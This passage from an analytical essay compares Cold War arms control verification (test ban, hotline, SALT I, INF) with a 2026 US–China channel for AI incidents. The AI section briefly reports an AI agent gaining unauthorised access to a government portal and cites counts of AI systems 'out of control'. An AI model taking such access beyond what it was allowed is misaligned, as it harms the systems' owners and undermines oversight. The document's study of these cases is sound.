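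The theory also explains why the treaty bans tests in deep space, even though they might go undetected. Kennedy thought a violator would gain little from them, and in the model, weaker monitoring is enough when there is less to gain from cheating.

Khrushchev's memoirs suggest that he had the motive Coe and Vaynman describe. He wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A memoir written years later is imperfect evidence, but a Soviet leader had little reason to invent a weakness. A top-secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 also described the main Soviet worry as military, since access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets. Britain had behaved similarly between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman quote the First Lord of the Admiralty, who feared in 1933 that inspection would expose the "bareness of the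 cupboard".

The need to protect secrets can explain why Khrushchev never offered more than three inspections, but not why his offers kept changing. He went from three to none, back to two or three, and then to none again in about two years, and the value of Soviet secrets is unlikely to have risen and fallen with his offers. He made the concession of December 1962 after a crisis and withdrew it after a misunderstanding that left him feeling badly treated.

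The Soviet government also objected on principle. SIPRI reports that Soviet officials saw attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as espionage, and thinks they sincerely believed this. So their delegate, Tsarapkin, insisted in late 1961 that disarmament come before inspection. This position is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's argument, since a disarmed state has fewer military secrets to lose.

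### How much checking is enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the amount of monitoring a state needs follows from the military stakes. Gallagher puts more weight on domestic politics in *The Politics of Verification*, a history of test ban policy from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the assumptions about verification behind US policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach.

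In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, Daley (2026) argues that instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable, and they sometimes exploit real uncertainty. In the quarrel over muffled explosions, for example, opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science. Daley also sees the figures of three and seven inspections as political judgments about acceptable doubt.

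The history of the American figure mostly supports this. It fell from 20 to seven partly because seismologists had sharply reduced their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes. But nothing in the seismology made seven adequate and six inadequate. By Colonel Smith's reckoning, a violator would have had little to fear from either number. Even seven would not have satisfied someone who demanded proof, though someone who only wanted to make cheating risky might have accepted three.

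Christian Herter, Eisenhower's last Secretary of State, would have accepted an imperfect verification system that discouraged cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. The senators' views mattered because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected to a test ban for a different reason. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only through an energetic programme of tests "in all environments". Inspections could not have met this objection, because even a perfectly verified ban would have stopped the tests the Chiefs wanted.

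Coe and Vaynman reply to accounts like Gallagher's that domestic opposition causes so much trouble only because the other side refuses the access that would satisfy the hawks. That may be true of senators who doubted that the United States could detect cheating, but it does not seem true of the Chiefs. In July 1965 the disarmament agency calculated that, because detection had improved, three inspections a year would reveal as much as seven would have in 1963. By that measure, Khrushchev's old offer would now have met the old American requirement. The Chiefs still opposed a total ban. They said that secret Soviet tests could shift the military balance. They also said that a few inspections would add little, since nobody would ask to inspect a test that the instruments had missed.

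However, what instruments could detect limited the political options. The dispute in Washington over verification was about underground tests. The Chiefs and the Senate eventually accepted a treaty that covered the other three environments without inspections. The Chiefs' conditions were that underground testing continue and that the United States improve its own means of monitoring the treaty.

### Why the same offer failed in 1959, 1961 and 1962

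Verifiability was not enough to produce a treaty, or there could have been one in 1959. Delcoigne recounts in *The Test Ban Treaty* that Britain and the United States proposed an initial ban in April 1959 covering only tests in the atmosphere and under water. In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, and in August 1962 they presented the full three-environment draft. None of these offers required inspectors on Soviet soil for the tests they would have banned. Michael Wright, a British delegate at Geneva, recalled that the Soviet Union refused a partial ban three times before accepting one.

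Bechhoefer (1973), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect*, reports that Soviet negotiators rejected the 1962 draft because it would let countries go on improving their weapons through underground tests. This objection was not about inspection. The negotiators also implied that if the United States tested underground, the Soviet Union would keep testing in the atmosphere. Leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to check, made the treaty easy to verify but unattractive to Moscow.

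When Khrushchev changed his mind, he said in East Berlin on 2 July 1963 that his government had proposed such a ban before and that the West had blocked it by demanding large-scale inspection. That was a fair complaint about the talks on a total ban, but it ignored the three Western offers.

#### The wish to go on testing

The exception for underground tests suited the American armed forces and weapons laboratories. In August 1963, before the Senate had voted, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing larger underground tests. One could conclude that the negotiators left out underground testing because the military wanted them to, and that verification was an excuse.

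But the Chiefs also wanted to test in the atmosphere, which the treaty banned. The United States had also formally proposed a total ban with seven inspections only three months before the Moscow talks. Goodby, too, traces the underground exception to the identification problem of 1958. The military's interest in underground tests better explains why the Senate approved the treaty than why the treaty had the limits it did.

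The exception, which Soviet negotiators had called a fatal flaw a year earlier, may also have become attractive to Moscow. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, Colonel Smith said that before the talks, Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had told the Soviet ambassador that the United States was ahead in tactical nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could catch up under an atmospheric ban. He also described talk of a tacit understanding that the Americans would limit their underground tests unless the Soviet side carried out too many of its own. Smith's records disagreed about whether Thompson had made this suggestion, so it is weak evidence.

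#### Fallout

Most of the public wanted an end to radioactive fallout. Anxiety had been growing since 1954, when a 15-megaton American test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with debris. Bechhoefer judges that all states considered less fallout to be the treaty's most important gain, and that the treaty reduced fallout almost as much as a total ban would have. Wright remembered a joke that the treaty was a "clean air bill", but said most of the negotiators had thought of it as arms control.

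Fear of fallout and ease of verification are hard to separate as explanations for the treaty, because the debris that frightened people also proved that an explosion was nuclear. The treaty's rule against debris crossing a border makes sense both as a health measure and as a limit that neighbours can check.

Concern about fallout explains why leaders were content with a ban that left out underground tests, but not why they failed to get the total ban that both sides still said they preferred. On 15 July Khrushchev told Harriman that the narrower treaty would satisfy the public about contamination but would not stop the arms race. Concern about fallout also does not explain why agreement came in 1963, since the public had been worried for years, although the more than 200 tests of 1961 and 1962 must have made the matter more urgent.

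#### China

China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, and its next steps mattered to both governments. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would pressure China to stop developing one, or at least isolate it. Harriman told Khrushchev that the United States believed no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. On that view, a three-environment ban would be enough, although some of Kennedy's advisers had doubts.

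Khrushchev was openly quarrelling with the Chinese leadership, which had sent Deng Xiaoping to hold talks with Soviet leaders at about the same time. In a telegram of 18 July, quoted by the Office of the Historian, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China as the one country refusing to join. This would help explain why Moscow welcomed an offer in 1963 that it had refused in 1962. But this was only Harriman's theory, and Khrushchev brushed aside his attempts to discuss a Chinese bomb. Isolating China also did not require a narrow treaty, since a ban on all tests would have isolated it just as well.

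#### The crisis and the existing draft

Wright believed that the shock of the Cuban crisis gave the final push towards a treaty. The order of events suggests that any push was indirect. The crisis may well have made both leaders keener to agree on something, but the first Soviet move after it was to offer inspections again, which made a wider treaty more likely. Khrushchev turned to the narrow treaty only after that offer failed.

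Lack of time was not why American officials chose the narrow treaty, either. On 10 June, Kennedy announced the Moscow talks and said their aim was a total ban. When senior officials met three days later, they mostly discussed an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which the Defense Department preferred. Thompson brought up the partial test ban, but several others doubted that it would achieve much. According to Smith, it received much more serious attention only after Khrushchev's speech of 2 July. The partial ban already had support in the Senate, where 34 members had proposed a resolution in late May urging it.

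The talks then went quickly because the negotiators had most of a treaty ready. The final text followed the Western draft of August 1962 closely, apart from the clauses on peaceful explosions and withdrawal. Wright concluded that diplomats should do the slow preparatory work even when it seems hopeless, so that they can act when political leaders change their minds.

Haste affected how carefully the American government examined the treaty. On 21 July, six days into the talks, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a paper on whether the ban was in the national interest. By his own account in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), CIA director John McCone replied that they had passed the point of decision, and that word of a reappraisal would leak and bring a rash of criticism. He wanted a paper making the case for the treaty instead, and McNamara withdrew his proposal.

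### Scope and timing

Verifiability explains most of the treaty's scope. The treaty separates tests that American officials could identify from outside the Soviet Union from those they could not, a division they had wanted since 1958. But the same seismology could have supported a total ban if the Soviet government had admitted more inspectors or Washington had accepted more doubt about compliance. Concern about fallout and the wish to continue testing also made the narrower treaty easier to accept.

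Verifiability explains very little of the timing. Each side could already monitor most atmospheric and underwater tests from outside when the West first offered a limited ban in 1959. By the summer of 1963, Khrushchev had become willing to accept one. The quarrel with China, the memory of the Cuban missile crisis and the better relations that followed Kennedy's speech all probably contributed, but we cannot tell from the American and British records how much each one mattered to him. Coe and Vaynman's theory is more useful for identifying which agreements are possible than for explaining when governments will make them. Vaynman's 2026 book looks for an explanation of timing in domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, but none of the three governments had changed its leader in the year before the Moscow talks.

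The strong claim, that the need for speed caused the narrow scope, therefore fails for the test ban. Five years of talks had not produced an agreed inspection system, and Khrushchev ruled one out before the drafting began. The negotiators could finish in ten days in 1963 because they had left inspections out. More time did not help afterwards either. In 1965, when the United States said it was ready to reconsider its requirements, the Soviet Union rejected technical talks and replied that the obstacles were political.

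## Communication links and other promises that need no inspectors

The hotline left the two governments almost nothing to verify. Neither gave up any weapons or weapons tests, and each could check the link by sending a message and waiting for a reply. Coe and Vaynman describe a conflict between proving compliance and exposing secrets. That conflict hardly arose with the hotline, because a message revealed only what its sender chose to include, and a teleprinter in a rival's capital did not reveal the location of missile bases.

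Nobody can check in advance whether a government will answer late, lie or stay silent when a link is used in an emergency. The same problem affects later promises to report accidents, including the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 26 October 1962 the American embassy in Moscow received a long letter in which Khrushchev suggested a way out. The last part reached the State Department nearly twelve hours later, because the embassy had to translate the letter, encode it and send it in sections. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. On 28 October Khrushchev was in such a hurry that he had his agreement to withdraw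 the missiles read out on Moscow radio.

The hotline can more plausibly be called a product of the crisis than the other agreement of 1963, though the idea was older. The United States had included fast communications in its disarmament proposals in April 1962. That December it proposed measures against accidental war, including communication links, advance notice of military movements and observation posts. Tsarapkin accepted only the communication link on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva eleven weeks later, on 20 June. The observation posts would have brought in foreigners, but this cannot fully explain why they were dropped, since Khrushchev himself proposed similar posts in July.

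The memorandum specified a telegraph circuit from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The link did not include a telephone. Typed text is less likely to be misunderstood than speech, and it gives the reader time to translate and think. Each leader would write in his own language, so each side supplied the other with teleprinters in its own alphabet.

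Commercially available machines encrypted the messages by combining each character with a random one from a paper tape. Each government used its embassy to send the other the tapes needed to read its messages. The tapes held only random characters and the machines were not secret, so neither side learned how the other protected its own communications.

The link opened on 30 August 1963. The first American message was the typing exercise about the quick brown fox, followed by the ten digits, which together use most of the keys. Operators then exchanged test messages around the clock, often passages of literature, so that both sides would soon notice a break in the circuit. A farmer's plough in Finland caused one such break.

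Each government also promised in the memorandum to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but the tests did not cover this. Washington could confirm that a machine in Moscow had received a message, but not how soon Khrushchev read it.

Washington and Moscow first used the link in earnest in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. One reason the message was useful is that Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet and could see whether the aircraft did as Johnson said.

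The hotline worked in December 1979, but the exchange settled nothing. President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter said on television that this was obviously false, because the Afghan president who had supposedly invited the Soviets had died in their takeover.

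### Nuclear accidents and incidents at sea

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It grew out of SALT I, which had opened almost two years earlier. The agreement requires each side to notify the other in several situations, with the hotline as the main channel for urgent messages. Each side could monitor the other's compliance with some of these duties much better than with others.

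| Duty under the 1971 agreement | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|
| Guard nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use | Almost nothing |
| Report an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war | An explosion, but not an accident that stopped short of one |
| Report unidentified objects on missile warning systems, if they could create a risk of war | Nothing, unless the news leaked |
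| Announce missile launches that go beyond national territory towards the other side | The launch itself, so a missing announcement would be obvious |

Only the duty to announce launches resembles the 1963 test ban, because a breach could be detected from abroad. The duty to report false alarms is much weaker. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Whether the Soviet silence broke the agreement is debatable, because each government judged for itself which alarms could lead to war.

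The agreement on incidents at sea, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, dealt with a more visible problem. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. The two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. They also agreed to warn of dangerous exercises on the high seas and to meet every year to review complaints.

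Monitoring the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement took no special effort, because the victim of a violation was always there to see it. A captain who found a gun pointing at his ship could photograph it and have the complaint raised at the next annual meeting. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in full view of American cameras. Both governments accepted that the collision had happened, but they argued about whether the American ships had a legal right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, whose encounters would have been much harder to document.

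Neither agreement was reached quickly. The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the delegations first met in October 1971. The negotiators had years to ask for inspectors but had no use for them, which suggests that haste does not generally explain why agreements left inspectors out.

### The AI channel of September 2026

Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents in nearly identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The White House said that the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence",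 President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The next exchange is due "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

The published terms include nothing beyond that. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers them in one of its eight items. It also states that the two armed forces will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

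Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not say what counts as an incident or what each would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* added that public statements did not show who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The 1963 memorandum, by contrast, specified the cable route and the number of teleprinters.

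Whether the channel is usable will depend on the threshold for reporting. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a count by the British organisation CLTR of 306 cases of AI systems out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If officials reported all of these, the serious ones would be hard to pick out. But if each government sets its own threshold, it can always decide that an embarrassing case falls below it. According to Huxiu, the main point still in dispute is who decides what is serious.

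Whatever the threshold for reporting, silence on the channel is hard to interpret. If, to use invented figures, there were a 30 per cent chance each year of an incident in China that should be reported, and American officials initially thought China equally likely to report it or hide it, then after a year without an alert they should put the probability that China would hide an incident at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 59 per cent. After three silent years it would be 74 per cent. American officials would grow more suspicious each year without ever knowing whether China had hidden anything, and Chinese officials would face the same problem in judging the United States.

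Other countries would be able to detect some incidents without inspectors. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. An intrusion like that leaves traces on the victim's computers, much as fallout leaves traces in a neighbouring country's air. But a model that misbehaves entirely inside its developer's data centre may leave no traces abroad.

A communication link also doesn't guarantee a prompt response. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

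#### The November round

Haste seems to have limited what the two sides settled in September. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* quotes people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time was very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. This is more direct evidence of time pressure than anything in the record of the test ban talks. According to the commentary, the two countries should settle which events to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. But what they left out in September was definitions and deadlines. Neither government's statement mentions inspection, and there is no sign that either wanted it.

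In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not specify them.

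The leaders discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether officials held the promised round of the dialogue or settled the details of the incident channel. The day after the summit, Bessent described an agreement on military AI, but in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he mentioned neither a session of the dialogue nor the channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month.

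According to Bessent, the military agreement is that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to monitor from outside, because a satellite that can detect a missile launch cannot show whether an officer weighed the decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. Promises of this kind do without inspectors, but unlike with the hotline, this is because the parties have not arranged to check them at all.

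#### Whether there was a crisis

The best candidate for a crisis is an incident in the Middle East. On 18 September, a week before the announcement, CNN reported that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship earlier in the year. An intelligence report prepared with the help of AI had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarises the story, which rests on four anonymous sources.

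Huxiu notes that American and Chinese officials met in New York two days after the story appeared, but that neither government has linked the meeting to the story. The meeting was a round of trade consultations that, according to China's commerce ministry, included the first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days is very little time to add a new subject to talks between governments, although officials may have known about the ship for months.

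An incident channel might not have helped with the ship anyway. The mistake arose within the American military, which did not know it had anything to report. Officers could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but the answer would have helped only if they believed it. The planned memorandum between the armed forces seems better suited to such a case.

A researcher had publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, had called for stricter regulation. The September agreement can fairly be called a response to this general alarm about AI. There isn't enough evidence to call it a response to a crisis, as the hotline was, because the two countries had not been through a public confrontation over AI.

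### Whether such agreements achieve anything

Critics can say that such agreements come quickly because they restrain nothing. The hotline did not remove any missiles. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

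The objection that quick agreements lack substance applies more to the hotline and the AI channel than to the agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted what captains could do. That agreement took four years from the first proposal, which partly supports the critics, since the agreement with more substance took longer. But a quick agreement can still have substance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was also drafted quickly, and it stopped a dangerous activity.

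Defenders of communication links reply that preventing a misunderstanding is valuable even if the number of weapons stays the same. The exchange over the *Liberty* supports them, though nobody can say what the Soviet government would have done without that exchange. They also argue that modest agreements lead to larger ones. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Chinese analyst Wang Zichen, who thinks that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make relations more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy can.

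The order of events is weak evidence for this second argument. The test ban came five weeks after the hotline, but Khrushchev had other reasons for accepting the treaty. The agreement on military AI came two months after the September announcement, but Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

A better example came in 1987, when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices with a dedicated link between them. The treaty they signed that December, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles, used the centres to carry its notifications, including notices of coming inspections. The centres could do this because they had staff on duty and the treaty defined what each notice had to contain. The AI channel would need staff on duty and defined contents for each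 notice before it could support a larger agreement.

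## Whether other quick agreements followed the same pattern

The idea that haste narrows agreements came from the test ban and the hotline, so they are poor evidence for it. The table lists eight other cases. Governments settled the main terms within about five weeks in five of them and took years in the other three. If haste makes governments give up inspection, the quick agreements should lack inspectors and the slow ones should have them.

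| Agreement | Crisis beforehand | Time from opening of talks to agreement | What it limited | How others checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba settlement, 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 2 days of letters, then 23 days of talks before the blockade ended | Soviet missiles and bombers in Cuba | Photographs from the air and counts at sea |
| UN resolution on weapons in orbit, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, a year earlier | 4 weeks from the public Soviet proposal | Nuclear weapons stationed in space | Each side's own tracking of satellites |
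| SALT I, 1972 | None | 2½ years | Long-range missile launchers and missile defences | National technical means |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | None | 2 years 8 months | Unannounced military exercises in Europe | On-site inspection |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | None | 6 years, with a long break | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | On-site inspection and national technical means |
| UN terms for Iraq, 1991 | Gulf War | 5 weeks from the end of fighting, with no real negotiation | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and longer-range missiles | On-site inspection |
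| Cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Attempted coup in Moscow | No talks; 8 days between the two announcements | Short-range nuclear weapons | No agreed method |
| Removal of Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | Sarin attack near Damascus | 3 days | All chemical weapons | On-site inspection |

The cases do not divide that way. Two of the five quick agreements sent inspectors into the country concerned, while SALT I sent none.

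The table also leaves out talks that failed, such as the test ban talks that collapsed in January 1963. If a demand for inspection causes a hurried negotiation to fail, there is no agreement to include. Quick agreements will therefore tend to lack inspectors, even if nobody dropped inspection to save time.

### The settlement over Cuba

Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to inspection at the height of the missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, Khrushchev proposed that people trusted by the UN Security Council check on site that Soviet missiles had left Cuba and American ones had left Turkey, if Cuba and Turkey consented. He wanted the withdrawal finished within a month. Kennedy replied the same day that he would lift the naval blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the missiles left under UN supervision. On 28 October, Khrushchev said he was ready to let UN representatives verify the dismantling.

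In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev were under more time pressure than any other leaders in the table, and they still included inspection in their agreement. But they made it without the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, who refused to let UN inspectors in. *Unsung Mediator*, a study of UN Secretary-General U Thant's role in the crisis, describes enormous Soviet pressure on Castro to give way.

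Negotiators in New York had to find a substitute. Thant suggested that Red Cross staff inspect Soviet ships at sea. Both governments agreed at first, but the inspections never happened. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, the Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov offered on 4 November to let the Americans check all 42 missiles on their way home. Soviet officials told the Americans when the ships would sail. American ships and aircraft came close, and the Soviet crews took the canvas covers off the missiles so that the Americans could count them. On 20 November Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his bombers too, and Kennedy ended the blockade.

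The Americans counted the missiles without inspectors, but they needed Soviet help, because a missile under canvas on a moving ship is hard to count unless the crew uncovers it. They also monitored Cuba from inside its airspace, where Cuban forces fired on their aircraft.

Impatience played some part later. In late November Kennedy's officials had to choose between continuing talks about UN inspection and ending them quickly. Former President Eisenhower and John McCloy, Kennedy's chief negotiator, favoured ending them and relying on overflights, partly because neither expected much from UN inspectors. Kennedy tried more talks anyway. A Soviet–Cuban draft would have let inspectors from non-aligned countries into Cuba if they could also inspect the rest of the Caribbean, including Florida. The talks ended in January 1963 with a joint letter in which the two sides admitted that they could not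 agree. Without the verification it wanted, Washington never formally promised Cuba that it would not invade.

Observation from the air and sea also missed nearly one hundred short-range nuclear weapons that stayed in Cuba after the missiles left, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. The United States learned of them only in 1992. Kuznetsov had told the Americans on 6 November that any nuclear weapons in Cuba would leave with the missiles, but counting missiles on deck could not show whether that was true. The weapons left on 1 December, after Khrushchev's envoy Anastas Mikoyan grew alarmed at Castro's hostility to the United States and decided not to hand them over to Cuba.

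### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The UN resolution of October 1963 seems to fit the claim better. On 19 September, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Four weeks later, the UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) welcomed the US and Soviet governments' stated intention not to station such weapons in space, and called on all other states to do the same. The resolution did not provide for inspection.

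However, Washington had begun to give up its demand for inspection before there was any hurry to reach an agreement. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* records the American position in April 1962 that a ban would require inspection of space vehicles and advance notice of every launch. That July, three months before the Cuban crisis, Kennedy asked "whether our position on insistence on inspection must be maintained on all subjects". His advisers had unanimously opposed a ban. Porteous (2025) explains in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that defence officials feared inspectors near American spacecraft would expose the spy satellite programme, which was so secret that the government did not admit that the agency running it existed.

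This time the Americans also had secrets to protect. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of possible inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on it, and Gromyko made his proposal soon afterwards. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed accepting inspection.

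At the same meeting William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, warned against acting too hastily and mentioned concern in Congress that the government was rushing. The officials responded by making the commitment weaker. The Office of the Historian notes that Kennedy thought a General Assembly resolution would avoid trouble with Congress. The Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, described it as the bottom rung of a ladder of obligations. According to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, the officials also agreed that the American statement should leave room to reopen verification later.

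The ban also covered bombs on satellites, which neither side could reliably detect. The United States could track a satellite but could not tell whether it carried a bomb. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, relied instead on the number of objects in orbit. There were few at the time, and he said that if 100 to 500 appeared, there would be reason to worry. That check no longer works, because more than 48,600 tracked objects are now in space, by Porteous's count.

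The Outer Space Treaty turned the promise into binding law in 1967, but the extra time had not brought inspection of satellites. The treaty allowed visits to installations on the moon but not to satellites in orbit. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* reports that American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. The Joint Chiefs complained in 1966 that the United States could not verify the ban. Other officials replied that a single bomb in orbit would not upset the military balance, and that a useful force would need many weapons and a lot of supporting activity, which would be very hard to hide. A February 1967 memo to the Defense Secretary acknowledged that a few weapons could reach orbit undetected.

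Later in 1967 the Soviet Union tested a missile designed to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. American monitoring detected the tests, but officials disagreed about whether they broke the treaty. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided they did not, because the test vehicles carried no nuclear warhead and came down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not forbid developing such a weapon. In 2024 the White House accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites. President Putin denied it, and the treaty has no procedure for determining whether the accusation is true.

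### SALT I and the protection of monitoring

The SALT I negotiators had time to bargain over inspectors but did not try to get any into the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, reports intensive research into ways to verify limits without access to the other side's territory.

The SALT I Interim Agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of launchers, meaning silos for land-based missiles and launch tubes on submarines. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but they could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The agreement therefore left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile, and both did so in large numbers. The need to verify limits without inspectors narrowed SALT I at least as much as it narrowed the test ban, even though neither government was rushing.

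The negotiators did use the time to make outside monitoring more dependable. Article V of the Interim Agreement, which the National Academies reprint, makes three rules:

- Each side uses its own technical means to check compliance, in ways consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. This covers a satellite in orbit, but a spy plane in the other side's airspace would be hard to defend under it.
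- Neither side interferes with monitoring of that kind. If an American satellite is photographing Soviet silos, the Soviet Union may not shoot it down, blind it or jam it.
- Neither side uses deliberate concealment that impedes the other's monitoring. A government may not cover its silos to stop the other side counting them. The rule does not require changes to existing building practices, however, so a shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof could carry on.

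Hiding missiles from the other side's satellites was only secrecy before 1972, but Article V made it a violation in itself. Satellites might well detect this violation, because a large new cover over a missile field is easy to photograph even if nobody can see what is underneath.

The word "deliberate" was open to interpretation. When the Soviet Union began encrypting its missile telemetry, American officials asked whether this was forbidden concealment. The SALT II agreement of 1979 explicitly banned encryption that impeded verification, but the two sides still disagreed about how much encryption that allowed.

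In October 1963, by contrast, Rusk could say only that the Soviet government "appeared to be tacitly accepting" reconnaissance satellites. Longer negotiations seem to have improved verification by protecting satellites, not by bringing in inspectors.

### The Soviet change of 1986–87

Quick US–Soviet agreements through the 1970s cannot show that haste kept inspectors out, because Moscow resisted inspection anyway. According to the National Academies, Khrushchev told Western visitors that agreeing to three inspections a year had used up his political credit with his colleagues. Later Soviet leaders resisted inspection through the SALT talks of the 1970s.

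Khrushchev had been willing to let UN inspectors into Cuba, so the Soviet refusal was not absolute. But the Soviets were removing their missiles from Cuba, and American aircraft had already photographed them. Inspectors there would have learned much less about Soviet defences than inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union.

Thirty-five states began meeting in Stockholm in January 1984 to agree on measures that would make it harder to prepare a surprise attack in Europe. On 29 August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to the conference and accepted on-site inspection, a change in Soviet policy. The delegations finished the Stockholm Document about three weeks later. It allowed a state that doubted another's compliance to demand an inspection, and the other state had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours. No state had to accept more than three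 of these inspections a year.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went further. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases to count the missiles and watched the Soviet army destroy them. They also permanently monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

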